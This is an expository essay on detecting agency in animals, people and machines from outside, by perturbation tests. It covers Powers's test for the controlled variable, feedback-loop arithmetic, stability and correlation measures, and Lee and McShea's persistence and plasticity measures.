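# Detecting agency from outside: perturbation tests, physical measurements and the role of the observer

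## What is being detected, and why watching is not enough

Agency detection is the attempt to find out from outside whether a system pursues goals. The system may be an animal, a growing tissue, a machine or a program. The observer usually has neither a full description of its parts nor trustworthy testimony from it. Biologists face this problem in single cells and embryos, engineers in control systems, and philosophers in the theory of action, but the experiments have much in common.

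A browser demonstration by the psychologist Richard Marken shows why the observer needs an experiment. *Detection of Intention* (Marken, 2012) displays a red car and three others that trail behind it along the same path. Only one of the three runs on a rule that keeps it behind the red car. The other two happen to take the same route. All three move in the same lively way, so a viewer cannot tell which one is following just by watching. The viewer can also change the red car's path by moving the mouse. The car that is following then turns after it, and the other two do not respond. A click selects the follower again at random so that the viewer can repeat the test.

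More watching cannot help here because, while nothing disturbs the red car, the descriptions "it stays behind the red car" and "it drives this particular path" predict the same position at every moment. Their predictions differ when the red car goes somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. Such agreement can have sources other than chance. For example, two commuters who leave home at the same hour and work in the same street will follow each other all year with no interest in doing so. This is a reply to the possible objection that Marken rigged the coincidence, and that few things in nature shadow one another so exactly by chance.

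Sometimes a disturbance occurs without the observer causing it. William Powers, the engineer whose control theory lies behind Marken's work, described in *Byte* (1979) a man steering along a straight road while the wind changes speed and direction every few minutes. A passenger who feels the gusts and watches the road learns that the car holds its line despite them, which a windless drive would not have shown. But the passenger can't control when the gusts come or what else they move.

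### Goals, perturbations and two ways to be wrong

*Agency* here means a system's capacity to pursue goals by acting on its surroundings or on itself, whether or not the system is conscious. A *goal* is a state that a system tends to bring about or keep, and restores by its own action when something disturbs it. This is close to common usage in the field. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes goals as states that a system tries to achieve and maintain despite obstacles or perturbations, and *What does it mean to be an agent?* (2023) likewise bases its account on changes that compensate for perturbations. From here on, a *perturbation* is a deliberate change that the observer makes to a system or its surroundings to see how the system responds, such as moving the mouse.

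The words "by its own action" matter because a trailer on a tow bar would also have turned to follow the red car, and a careless tester would have mistaken it for the purposeful follower. The trailer does not correct its own course, though. The car in front pulls it through the bar, and it would go anywhere else it was dragged.

Observers can describe the same system in two ways. A *mechanical model* predicts behaviour from causes and rules without mentioning goals. A *goal-based model* predicts it by assuming that the system acts to reach some goal, given what it can sense. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having beliefs and desires. The code that moves Marken's purposeful car is a good mechanical model of it. Finding a mechanism therefore does not rule out a goal, even if the mechanism explains all of the behaviour.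 *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) makes this point with a thermostat. A physical description can cover every opening and closing of the circuit without mentioning that the thermostat regulates a room's temperature.

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* credits a system with a goal it does not have, and a *miss* overlooks a goal it does have. Philosophers tend to use other names for these errors. Wong worries about "over-attribution" and about a chauvinism that recognises agency only in systems built or behaving like familiar agents. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), the biologist Michael Levin argues that an observer who ascribes hopes and dreams to a thermostat gains nothing in prediction or control, while one who treats a capable system as mere hardware has to micromanage what the system could have done unaided. Which error is worse depends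 on the case, and a tester who guards only against false alarms will miss more real goals.

### The same end by different means

The idea that obstacles reveal a goal is older than computers. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a nearby magnet, and Romeo goes to Juliet in just as straight a line if nothing is in his way, so an onlooker cannot yet tell the two cases apart. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never pass around its sides to the magnet. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo soon climbs it or finds some other way to Juliet. With him, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

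James made the same comparison with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rise from the bottom of a pail of water, and if someone inverts a jar of water over them, they stay caught against its upturned bottom, although a short descent to the rim would free them. A frog that needs air also swims straight up, but when the jar blocks its way, it explores, goes back down and comes out around the rim.

James concluded from these cases that the criterion for the presence of mind is the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to reach them. He did not think a useful result was sufficient, since digestion and plant growth also serve the organism, and he supposed that most of his readers attributed those to automatic mechanism. The stronger evidence is how a system responds to changed conditions. Inorganic matter reaches a different end each time conditions change, whereas an intelligent agent acts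 differently but reaches the same end. James's criterion therefore already requires interference, because it concerns what a system would do if its path were blocked, and even a long record of undisturbed behaviour may never show that.

### Purpose as feedback

James could not explain how a goal could steer anything. *Doing Research on Purpose* (2014), Marken's book on Powers's theory, credits James and other early psychologists with the right intuitions but says they lacked the understanding to build a science on them. The idea that a goal could influence the present understandably seemed close to mysticism to scientists trained in Newtonian physics, because a goal is a future state and causes come before their effects.

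A negative feedback loop avoids this problem. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, uses a sensor to compare the room's temperature with the setting, and turns the heating on if the room is too cold. As the air warms, the gap between reading and setting closes, and the heating goes off. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the sequence starts again. The feedback is called "negative" because its effect works against the deviation that caused it. Positive feedback adds to the deviation, as when a microphone too near its own loudspeaker begins to howl. The thermostat responds to the present gap, not to anything in the future, and an observer sees the closing of that gap as the approach to a goal.

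Gary Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose* recommends a home experiment with a toilet cistern. With the lid off, a light push on the flush lever lets out some of the water. The float sinks, the valve opens, and the tank refills to its previous level. As Cziko's chapter explains, the open valve lets in the water that lifts the float, and the float then closes the valve, so in a roundabout sense the valve closes itself. This loop also explains why movements are a poor guide to goals. *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control*, a paper on health that applies Powers's theory, points out that the gap between the goal and the current state, not the goal alone, directs the action. The same goal can therefore produce quite different actions on different days, though an observer can still predict the state that the system keeps.

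In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow used this loop to give a general account of purpose. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but the ideas behind it helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

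The three men treated every object from outside, by what goes in and what comes out. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A roulette wheel is designed to have no such final condition. A clock was built for a purpose, but its movement doesn't tend toward a final condition either, so it also fails the test. A gun fails because it can be fired at random as well as for a purpose. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes. The three men gave the old and suspect term "teleological" a meaning engineers could use by reserving it for purposeful behaviour in which the remaining error relative to the goal controls the object during the act.

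Two examples from Rosenblueth and colleagues show how a test can miss purpose. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that no signal could travel from eye to muscle in time to change the movement. A tester who moved the frog just after the strike began would see the snake miss without correcting its aim, and might fail to detect the purpose behind the strike. The perturbation has to come while the system can still respond to it. The other example is a light-seeking machine that overshoots its target, turns back too hard, and swings wider each time until it loses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as a glass of water nears the mouth. Someone who counted only successes would find no purpose in the machine or the patients, though the widening swings around the target are evidence of a feedback loop.

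The weak spot of the essay is the phrase "may be interpreted", and the essay concedes that its definition of purpose is vague. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticised this looseness. He observed that if behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, as the essay defines it, then a static object among moving ones is behaving. The objection seems fair, although it damages the broad definition of behaviour more than the narrow one of teleology. The phrase "may be interpreted" also brings an observer into the definition of purpose, which raises the question of how far the verdict depends on who is looking.

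The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, quoted at length in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, held that feedback, like other machine theories, fails to explain wound-healing, regeneration and the self-correction of embryos. He traced these to the organism's character as an open system. He may have been right, but it makes little difference for detection. A tester who injures a tissue and sees it rebuild the missing form has evidence of a goal as defined above, whichever mechanism is responsible.

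### Three questions that run together

We can ask three separate questions about a system: whether it pursues a goal, which goal it pursues, and whether any experience accompanies the pursuit. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

By the definition given here, a thermostat pursues a goal and so has a very modest kind of agency. Readers who find this too permissive can ask instead how much agency a system has, as Levin does. Wong separates the question of whether a system is an agent from the question of whether a given movement is an action. A leg may kick on purpose or because a doctor tapped the knee, and the two can look the same from outside. People are often surer whether a system is an agent than whether any one of its movements is an action. Wong also doubts that behaviour alone can settle whether a system is an agent, since observers would surely stop calling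 it one if they learned that nothing inside it could plausibly support agency. In the trailer's case, a glance at the tow bar would have settled the question.

An observer can know that a system has a goal without knowing which one. Powers's essay in *Byte* also has a programmer, Chip, who is working on a subroutine, and it lists several accurate descriptions of the same actions. If Chip replaces the subroutine with a jump instruction, he is still writing the same program. If he buys a microphone and speaks the letters, he uses different muscles but still does everything further down the list. Each substitution shows that one description was incidental, because Chip gave up what it described and kept doing the rest. A paper on hearing, *How Purposeful Adaptive Responses to Adverse Conditions Facilitate Successful Auditory Functioning* (2025), gives a more everyday example, in which a person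 walks toward someone who is talking. The walker's goal may be to understand the words rather than, as an observer would first guess, to be near the talker. If so, the walker will stop wherever the speech becomes clear enough. An observer could test this by having the talker speak louder, which should shorten the walk only if the goal is to understand.

Having a goal is different from having experiences, but an argument for the first can easily turn into a claim about the second. James describes a stock experiment of nineteenth-century physiology. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes reasoned that the acid could not be a mere trigger, because pulling the right trigger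 of a shotgun never fires the left barrel. This is an argument that the frog has a goal. But in James's telling, the frog also stays in "a state of disappointment" until some movement succeeds. That is a claim about feeling, and the frog's use of its left foot is no evidence for it. James declined to say whether Pflüger and Lewes had done justice to their premises.

*Information Processing*, a history of ideas in cognitive psychology, reproduces a passage in which Wiener describes picking up a pencil. Nobody wills the separate muscles to contract; the arm moves so that the amount by which the pencil is "not yet picked up" shrinks at each stage. The nervous system needs a report of the remaining gap, which Wiener says may be conscious or unconscious. Levin believes that sentience is fundamentally tied to goal-directed activity. On that view, detecting a goal would be relevant to sentience,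 but the theory needs its own support. The tests provide evidence only about whether there is a goal and which goal it is, since a system with experience and one without could correct the same error by the same movements.

A tester guesses the system's goal and interferes with its progress towards that goal, as the mouse disturbs the red car. If the system compensates, the tester blocks its usual route to see whether it finds another, then tries training and signals to learn what kind of influence changes its behaviour. The tester then takes physical measurements. Levin claims that physics finds only mechanism because its instruments, such as rulers and voltmeters, are "low-agency tools". Finally, the tester writes down a goal-based model and a mechanical one and compares how well they predict what the system does next.

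## Disturbing a suspected goal: the test for the controlled variable

In the car demonstration, the viewer knows the goal and only has to find out which of three cars has it. Usually an observer has no list of possible goals. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, describes a test for this situation. The tester looks for a *controlled variable*, a quantity that the system holds near some value, called the *reference value*, by counteracting disturbances. For the thermostat in the earlier example, the controlled variable is the room's temperature and the reference value is 20 degrees.

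### The steps of the test

The tester begins by guessing which variable is controlled. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, uses the example of a beaver building a dam. Perhaps the beaver builds to silence the sound of running water. If so, the controlled variable is the loudness of the water as the beaver hears it, and the reference value is silence.

The tester then works out how a disturbance would change this variable if nothing opposed it. The disturbance could be a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, and the tester could first use a sound meter to measure how much noise it adds when no beaver is around. The tester then turns on the loudspeaker near the beaver. If the noise rises by the predicted amount and stays there, the beaver is not controlling it. If the noise soon drops back, the tester checks whether the beaver brought it down. In Marken's example, the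 beaver does so by piling material around the loudspeaker. The check is needed because the noise could also have dropped for an unrelated reason, such as a flat battery.

A system can only control what it senses, so Powers also requires checking that the system senses the variable. If the tester could stop the beaver from hearing the water, the beaver should leave the loudspeaker alone and the noise should stay loud. If the beaver kept piling material on it, it would be sensing the water in some other way or controlling something else. The tester can then let the beaver hear again but take away its mud and branches. The noise should again stay loud, but the beaver should keep trying to reduce it, perhaps by other means.

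The tester tries other disturbances as long as the guess survives, and revises it and starts again if it fails. Marken would continue until the experimenter is convinced that every disturbance that should affect the variable has little or no effect, and would still call the conclusion tentative. A single failure is stronger evidence than a single success, as long as the system was able to resist the disturbance. As of 2009, nobody had carried out the test systematically on dam building, though Marken cites observations suggesting that beavers may control water noise along with other variables.

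The controlled variable can be quite abstract. Marken also describes an experiment in which Powers asked people to keep the name of a particular US president on a screen while a disturbance shifted the display to earlier or later presidents. The subjects succeeded, though they had to remember the order of the presidents to know which way to move the handle. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, report work by Sergio Pellis and Heather Bell on rats and cockroaches whose food other animals were trying to steal. Frame-by-frame video analysis showed that the animal with the food kept a minimum distance from the robber while its movements varied a great deal.

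### How a feedback loop shrinks a disturbance

A heated room makes the arithmetic of the test easy to follow. Let d be the temperature the room would have without heating, which depends on the weather, and let o be the number of degrees that the heater adds. The room's temperature, q, is the sum of the two:

q = o + d

Suppose that this heater, unlike one that simply switches on and off, runs harder the further the room is below the reference value r:

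o = G(r − q)

G is the *loop gain*, which measures how strongly the system's output responds to an error. Here it is the number of degrees of heating that the heater supplies for each degree of error. (Powers gives negative feedback a negative gain, so his figures have the opposite sign.) Putting the second equation into the first gives q = Gr − Gq + d. Collecting the terms in q then gives the temperature at which the room settles:

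q = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

If r is 20 degrees, G is 19 and d is 10, then q is (380 + 10)/20, or 19.5 degrees, and the heater contributes 9.5. If the weather turns cold and d falls to 0, q falls to 19 and the heater's contribution rises to 19. An unheated room would have cooled by 10 degrees, but this one cools by only half a degree. The loop has reduced the effect of the disturbance to 1/(1 + G), or a twentieth, of its unopposed size.

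The room never quite reaches 20 degrees because the heater only runs when there is an error. A higher gain would leave a smaller error, and a gain of zero would let the whole disturbance through. If G were −0.5, the feedback would be positive and the 10-degree fall would become a 20-degree fall. A tester can therefore tell whether a system opposes, amplifies or does not affect a disturbance by comparing the observed effect with the effect expected without opposition. Powers expected amplification to be rare in nature, because positive feedback amplifies usefully only within a narrow range of gains just short of instability.

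The equation gives the temperature at which the room settles, but not how it gets there. When d drops to 0, the heater is still adding 9.5 degrees, so the room is at 9.5 and the error is 10.5. A heater that jumped straight to 19 times the error would add 199.5 degrees. Powers showed that a step-by-step calculation works only if the output moves just part of the way towards its computed value at each step. In this room, moving one-twentieth of the way from 9.5 to 199.5 brings the heater to exactly 19. With steps of more than a tenth of the way, the temperature would swing more and more widely. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, states the general rule that a loop with a higher gain has to respond more slowly. A tester who measures too soon after a disturbance may therefore do so before the system has had time to correct the error.

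In the room example, either blocking step lets the room cool by the full 10 degrees when d falls to 0. If the sensor sticks at 19.5 degrees, the thermostat's signal to the heater doesn't change, and the heater goes on adding 9.5 degrees. If the tester instead jams the heater at 9.5, the signal grows as the room cools.

### Measuring the resistance

Powers tried the method on people. A subject held a control stick that moved a short bar of light up and down a screen, while a computer added a random, slowly changing disturbance to the bar's position. The position was the sum of the stick's effect and the disturbance, just as the room's temperature is the sum of o and d. The subject could see the bar but not the disturbance.

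When Powers asked practised subjects to hold the bar level with the centre of the screen, they kept it there with a typical error of about 2% of full scale. The handle's movements were an almost exact mirror image of the disturbance. Powers estimated the subjects' loop gain, in the sign convention used here, at 30 or more. They did equally well when he asked them to hold the bar at another position of their choice, so the reference value came from the subject and not from the apparatus. In a third experiment, they kept the bar moving in a slow rhythm even though the disturbance made the handle's movements irregular.

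Powers next put four bars on the screen, each with its own disturbance. The one handle moved all four, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. The subject chose one bar and held it as steady as possible, and the tester had to find out which. For this Powers used a number that he called the stability factor, S. It compares the variance of each bar's position, which is the average squared deviation from its mean, with the variance to expect if the handle and the disturbance had nothing to do with each other. The expected variance is the sum of the variances that the two contribute. In symbols:

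S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

S is zero if the system does not control the variable. It is negative if the system's behaviour stabilises the variable, and positive if the behaviour destabilises it.

Suppose that in the heated room d has a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 degrees). The room's temperature changes by a twentieth as much as d, so its variance is 100/400, or 0.25. The heater's contribution changes by nineteen-twentieths as much as d, in the opposite direction, so its variance is 90.25. Adding the variances of d and the heater's contribution gives an expected variance of 190.25. The ratio of the expected to the observed standard deviation is the square root of 190.25/0.25, about 27.6, so S is about −26.6.

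Powers's subjects typically scored between −4 and −9 on the bar they were controlling. He put the odds of such scores without control at between one in thousands and one in billions. For the other bars, S was between +1 and −1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. The subjects' scores are less extreme than the room's, probably because people react with a delay and their hands are not perfectly steady, which the room's equations leave out.

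In Marken's *Nature of Control* (2014), an online tracking task, "stability" means something different. It is the variation expected if the person had done nothing, divided by the observed variation. A value of 1 means no control, and a value far above 1 means good control. For the heated room, the ratio is 100/0.25, or 400, using variances, and 20, which is exactly 1 + G, using standard deviations. This version is easier to interpret when there is only one variable. Powers's version suits the four bars better, because the movements that steady one bar also shake the other three. Compared with what would happen if the subject did nothing, the subject would seem to be destabilizing those three. Powers avoids this by counting the handle's movements in the expected variance.

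Both numbers measure how much a variable moves, so the tester does not need to know its reference value. For example, *Nature of Control* invites the user to keep the cursor about an inch to the right of the target. The average distance from the target is then large, which suggests poor control, but the stability figure is also large, which indicates good control. A tester who assumed that the user was aiming for the target would miss the goal that the user was achieving.

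Powers then covered the controlled bar with a strip of cardboard, and the subject could no longer control it. Covering any or all of the other bars made no difference, which shows that the cardboard did not simply distract the subject.

The handle's movements reveal less about the subject than they appear to. In another experiment, Powers altered how the handle moved the bar, so that a given handle movement had less effect near the centre of the screen than near the edges. The subjects' movements changed to compensate. The bar stayed as steady as before, and most subjects did not notice the change. Marken gives the everyday example of a cyclist who has to squeeze the brakes harder on a wet road. To an observer, the cyclist seems to have become more responsive to pedestrians who step out, although only the road has changed. Powers called this the "behavioral illusion". In a loop with high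 gain, the relation between disturbance and action mostly reflects the surroundings through which the action works. A tester can use the action as evidence that the system is opposing the disturbance, but should be slow to infer the system's inner workings from the pattern of the action.

### Marken's "mind reading" program

In *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, Marken turns the four-bar experiment into a game. Three characters move around the screen as a stream of doughnuts comes towards them. The player picks one character and uses the mouse to steer it around the doughnuts or into them. The mouse moves all three characters at once, so an onlooker cannot tell which one the player is steering on purpose. When the program identifies the chosen character, that character changes into someone else. The player can then switch to another character to see whether the program will identify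 that one too.

The program applies a different disturbance to each character and continuously calculates the correlation between the character's movements and its disturbance. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relation. To steer the chosen character, the player has to cancel its disturbance, so its movements correlate only weakly with that disturbance. The other two characters move with their own disturbances, and the mouse also moves them as the player corrects for a disturbance they do not share. If the disturbances are independent and equally large, and the player holds the chosen character still, the correlation for each of the others should be about 0.7. The program picks the character with the lowest correlation. The method works without information about where the player wants the character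 to go, which changes with every doughnut.

The heated room shows the limit of this method. Its temperature is 19 + d/20, so a graph of q against d is a straight line and the correlation between them is exactly 1, as it would be in a room with no heater. Someone who relied on correlation alone would conclude that nothing controls the temperature, even though the heater reduces the disturbance's effect to a twentieth of what it would otherwise be. Correlation measures how reliably two quantities move together, not how far they move. The tester should therefore also check the slope of the graph, which is 0.05 degrees of room temperature per degree of disturbance in the heated room and 1 in the unheated one.

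Noise is one reason why correlations work better with people. If the heated room's temperature also wanders, for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the correlation drops to about 0.24, while the slope is still 0.05. Another reason is the way people correct errors. Powers's data suggested that the size of an error sets the handle's speed rather than its position. In such a loop, the error is largest when the disturbance is changing fastest, which is usually not when the disturbance is largest. Over a long run, the error and the disturbance are therefore almost uncorrelated.

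A system that controls its input can still show a strong statistical relation between input and output. In the noise-free room, the heater's output is always 19 times the error, so input and output are perfectly correlated. Mansell and Carey therefore go too far when they present the absence of a reliable relation as a general prediction of Powers's theory. The prediction does fit Powers's tracking experiments, where the correlation between the positions of the bar and the handle was normally below 0.1, while the correlation between the handle and the invisible disturbance was normally above 0.99 in magnitude. Marken later used the same disturbance on two trials, as his 2009 paper recounts. The subject's hand movements were nearly identical both times, but the cursor's movements were not highly correlated between trials. So the visible cursor did not trigger the hand movements one by one,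 although it was the subject's only source of information about the disturbance.

A low correlation can also occur when nobody is controlling anything. The disturbance may never have reached the variable, or it may be too weak to show up among the other influences on it. One of three correlations is also nearly always the lowest, even if the player has let go of the mouse and the disturbances are moving all three characters freely. Checking the size of the effect would expose these false alarms.

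### The ball in the bowl

One objection to the test is that many things resist disturbance without having goals. A ball pushed from the bottom of a bowl rolls back. Jeffery (2003), in *Mechanical stability illustrated*, gives the usual explanation that gravity pulls the ball back to the lowest point while friction and drag damp its motion. SERC's *Equilibrium, Stability, and Behavior over time*, a university teaching page, links stable equilibria like this one to negative feedback loops. If resistance to disturbance were enough to pass the test, we would have to credit the ball with the goal of being at the bottom, and hanging lamps and floating corks with similar goals.

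One reply is that the objection relies on a bad prediction. The tester has to predict the disturbance's effect from all the known forces, which for a ball in a bowl include gravity and the push of the sloping sides. Suppose that, given these forces, a steady push should hold the ball 2 centimetres from the centre, and the tester finds it there. The observed effect matches the expected one, so there is no resistance left to explain. The ball would seem to resist only if the tester had predicted the result for a flat table. The heated room is different, because heat loss through its walls should cool it by 10 degrees, but it cools by only half a degree.

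However, the thermostat and the heater are also known, so a tester who took them into account would correctly predict a fall of half a degree and again find nothing left to explain. To use this reply, the tester must first decide what belongs to the system and leave the system's own contribution out of the prediction. That is easy if the system is the ball, since neither gravity nor the bowl is part of it. It is harder if someone proposes that the system is the ball and the bowl together, because part of the force that restores the ball then comes from inside the system.

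Blocking the sensor helps with this harder case. If the tester insulates the thermostat's sensor from the room's air, the room no longer resists the cold, even though the heater, its fuel and the walls are unchanged. Powers's strip of cardboard had the same effect on his subjects. The tester can't do this with the ball and bowl, because they have no separate source of information about the ball's position that the tester could block while leaving the restoring force in place. Flattening the bowl removes the force itself. Blocking the sensor seems the best of the replies, because it works for the ball alone and for the ball and bowl together.

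The tester can also look for a power source. When the ball is pushed up the side of the bowl, it rolls back using energy from the push and never returns more than it received. The heater burns fuel, and a weak signal from the sensor controls a much larger flow of energy. If the tester cuts off the fuel, the resistance stops. But a power source is poor evidence by itself, since many things without goals use energy. A candle flame burns wax and straightens up after a draught bends it, but the rising of hot gas is enough to explain this.

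People still disagree about how to classify systems whose sensor the tester cannot separate from the rest. Some heating cables contain a material whose electrical resistance rises as it warms, so the cable gives off less heat when hot and more when cold. The cable draws power, and its temperature changes less than it would if the heating were constant. But the same material both senses and heats, so a tester cannot disable one function without the other. Those who think a goal requires an internal comparison between a sensed value and a reference value will say the cable has no goal. The definition used here requires only that the system restore a state by its own action, and the cable barely meets it.

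Powers's algebra does not settle whether a separate sensor is necessary, because he deliberately derived it without assuming anything about the inside of the system. The question matters more for living tissue than for cables, because the same chemistry in a cell may well both sense and act. If it does, a tester who insisted on finding a separate sensor would miss real goals.

Many systems combine the two kinds of stability. A person standing with feet apart is steady partly because the stance is wide and partly because the muscles continually make small corrections. If the tester interferes with the person's sense of balance, only the corrections should weaken. The useful result is how much of the resistance disappears.

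### Choosing the disturbances

A disturbance should be large enough that its unopposed effect would stand out from the variable's ordinary variation, but small enough for the system to counteract. Suppose the heater can add at most 25 degrees. If d falls to −10, the equation gives a room temperature of 18.5 degrees, but that would take 28.5 degrees of heating. The room will settle at 15 degrees instead, and any further fall in d will lower the room temperature by the same amount. A tester who experimented only in such weather would conclude that nothing controls the temperature.

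The direction of the disturbance can also matter. The heater cannot cool the room, so on a summer day when d is 25 degrees, the temperature follows the weather. Powers discusses a similar one-sided case, in which an animal gets one pellet of food for every n presses of a lever. If it controls the rate at which food arrives and the tester adds free pellets at a rate d, it should press at the rate n(r − d). If its reference value r is 10 pellets an hour and each pellet takes five presses, it should press 50 times an hour with no free food, 30 times with four free pellets an hour and not at all with ten. Powers reports that observations agree with this prediction, and he recommends the method for measuring a reference value. With more than ten free pellets an hour, food will arrive faster than the reference value, and the animal cannot slow it down because it has already stopped pressing.

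The right speed for a disturbance depends on the system. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's snake could not correct its strike because the strike was over too soon. Powers limited his disturbances to about 0.2 cycles per second, so even the fastest full swing took around five seconds and his subjects could keep up. A very slow disturbance leaves time for the reference value to change, which will look like a failure to resist. If the tester compares a room in January with the same room in June, somebody may have turned the thermostat down in between.

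The disturbance should also be independent of everything else that affects the variable, and the system should not be able to predict it. Powers first used disturbances that rose and fell in a regular wave, and a critic suggested that the subjects were memorising them. Powers thought this impossible, since the subjects could not see the disturbance, but he switched to a random sequence that would repeat only after 37,000 hours. When there are several candidate variables, each needs its own disturbance. If two of Marken's characters had the same disturbance, the player would cancel it for both and no calculation could tell them apart. Mansell and Carey add that the measurements should be unobtrusive enough not to become disturbances themselves.

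A tester can meet all these conditions and still fail to identify the goal, because most disturbances affect several variables at once. Marken makes this point in reply to critics who think it is enough to put a small heater next to a thermostat's sensor and watch the furnace turn down. He points out that the furnace would do the same if the system were controlling humidity. Warming air lowers its relative humidity, so a system that used the furnace to keep the air dry would also run it less. To tell the two apart, the tester could add moisture to the air while keeping its temperature constant. The furnace should then turn up if the system controls humidity and stay the same if it controls temperature.

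Powers's last experiment, which again used four bars, poses the same problem in a purer form. He asked subjects to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of a single bar. Many were baffled at first, but most eventually found one, such as keeping bars 1 and 4 level with each other or keeping three bars in a straight line. Powers counted 16 things a subject could control with the handle, though only one at a time. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a subject is controlling the position of bar 1 or its distance from bar 4. A disturbance to bar 1 alone changes both, so the subject will oppose it in either case. If the tester instead pushes both bars up by the same amount, the distance stays the same, and only a subject controlling the position of bar 1 has a reason to move the handle.

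Natural conditions seldom provide such a convenient disturbance. Marken notes that researchers have proposed several visual variables that people might control when they run to catch a ball, including the ball's apparent path, its velocity and its acceleration. In 2009 he thought the tests needed to decide between them were still missing. The study he considered closest to a proper test used a Frisbee instead of a ball. A Frisbee's path varies in flight, which disturbs the variable the catcher may be controlling.

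Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, argues that what an experimenter can learn about a system depends on the structure and variety of the perturbations. He would judge a model of someone's behaviour by how well it reproduces responses to perturbations not used to build it. A tester can apply the same standard to guesses about a goal by holding back one disturbance for which the remaining guesses predict different responses, and writing down those predictions before applying the disturbance.

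## Blocking the route: tests of persistence and alternative means

The subjects in Powers's tracking experiments started more or less at their goal and only had to stay there. A salmon swimming upstream has to travel to its goal, and an observer mostly sees the journey. Philosophers of biology have long discussed two marks that suggest a journey has a goal. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is the tendency to reach the same goal from different starting points. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) illustrates both with a homing torpedo. The torpedo shows persistence if the noise of passing whales draws it off course and it turns back towards the target ship once they have gone. It shows plasticity by finding the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or from the west.

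### From definition to measurement

Both marks come from attempts to define goal-directedness. According to Lee and McShea's history of the subject, Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to modify its behaviour with respect to its target. Braithwaite proposed plasticity as the distinguishing mark, meaning movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Lee and McShea cite his 1953 book, while Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, dates the concept to 1947. Both proposals were too broad, because they also covered the ball in the bowl, which reaches the bottom from any point on the side.

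The philosopher Ernest Nagel kept persistence and plasticity but added the condition that when one part of the system changes, other parts have to change in a way that corrects for it. If the target ship moves, the sound reaches the torpedo from a new angle, and several parts respond in turn until the rudder has turned the torpedo toward the ship. The ball has no such parts. Philosophers never agreed on a definition of goal-directedness, and Lee and McShea postponed the search for one. They take systems that people already agree are goal-directed and measure how persistent and how plastic each one is.

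To measure persistence, they count moves. Let N be the number of moves a system makes in some region, G the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R the proportion that would do so if it moved at random. Persistence is then

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

P is 0 for a random walker and 1 for a system that always moves closer. R is one half on an open line, but walls and corners change it. If a corner leaves only moves towards the goal, even a random walker must move closer, so P is undefined there.

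Plasticity here is 1/S, where S is the slope of a straight line fitted to the length of each path to the goal plotted against its starting distance. A system that always takes the shortest path has a slope and a plasticity of 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres of path, plasticity is 0.5.

Lee and McShea tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. They recorded each bacterium's position every half-second. In one stretch of the channel, 14,329 of 27,560 moves (52%) were towards the higher concentration, a bias too slight to notice by watching one bacterium for a minute. P for that stretch is (0.52 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.04, and most of the channel gave similar values.

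They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid. Over 40 trials, the subject began to feel the warmth at an average distance of about four grid units. Between one and two units from the source, 89 of 136 moves were in the right direction. R was 0.38 there, which makes P 0.44. Between four and twelve units away, P ranged from 0.09 to 0.26. P was probably above zero at that distance because, even without feeling heat, the subject avoided the edges and searched systematically.

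The person's plasticity was only 0.18, against 0.71 or 0.50 for the bacteria, depending on where Lee and McShea drew the finishing line. They warn against comparing the two species because the set-ups were so different. The bacterial figures are also doubtful because the study could only include bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, and a bacterium that starts far away gets there in time only if it swims fairly directly. Leaving out those that swam less directly should flatten the slope and raise the plasticity. Lee and McShea acknowledge the selection but see no reason to think it biases the slope, which seems optimistic.

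A more basic limitation of the measures for detecting goals is that the tester has to know where the goal is before counting any moves. Lee and McShea also did not disturb the bacteria or the person, because they treat persistence as the tendency to move towards the goal from any point, however the system got there. A ball sinking through syrup to the bottom of a bowl would score close to 1 on both measures. Lee and McShea accept that the scores alone are not enough to determine whether a system is goal-directed. The scores are more useful for comparing a system's behaviour before and after the tester interferes with it.

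### Four ways to interfere

A robot vacuum cleaner crosses the kitchen every evening and stops at its charging dock. It may be heading for the dock, or it may be replaying a fixed series of movements that ends there. The simplest test is to start it somewhere else. If it is replaying its movements, it will miss the dock by the same distance that the tester moved its starting point.

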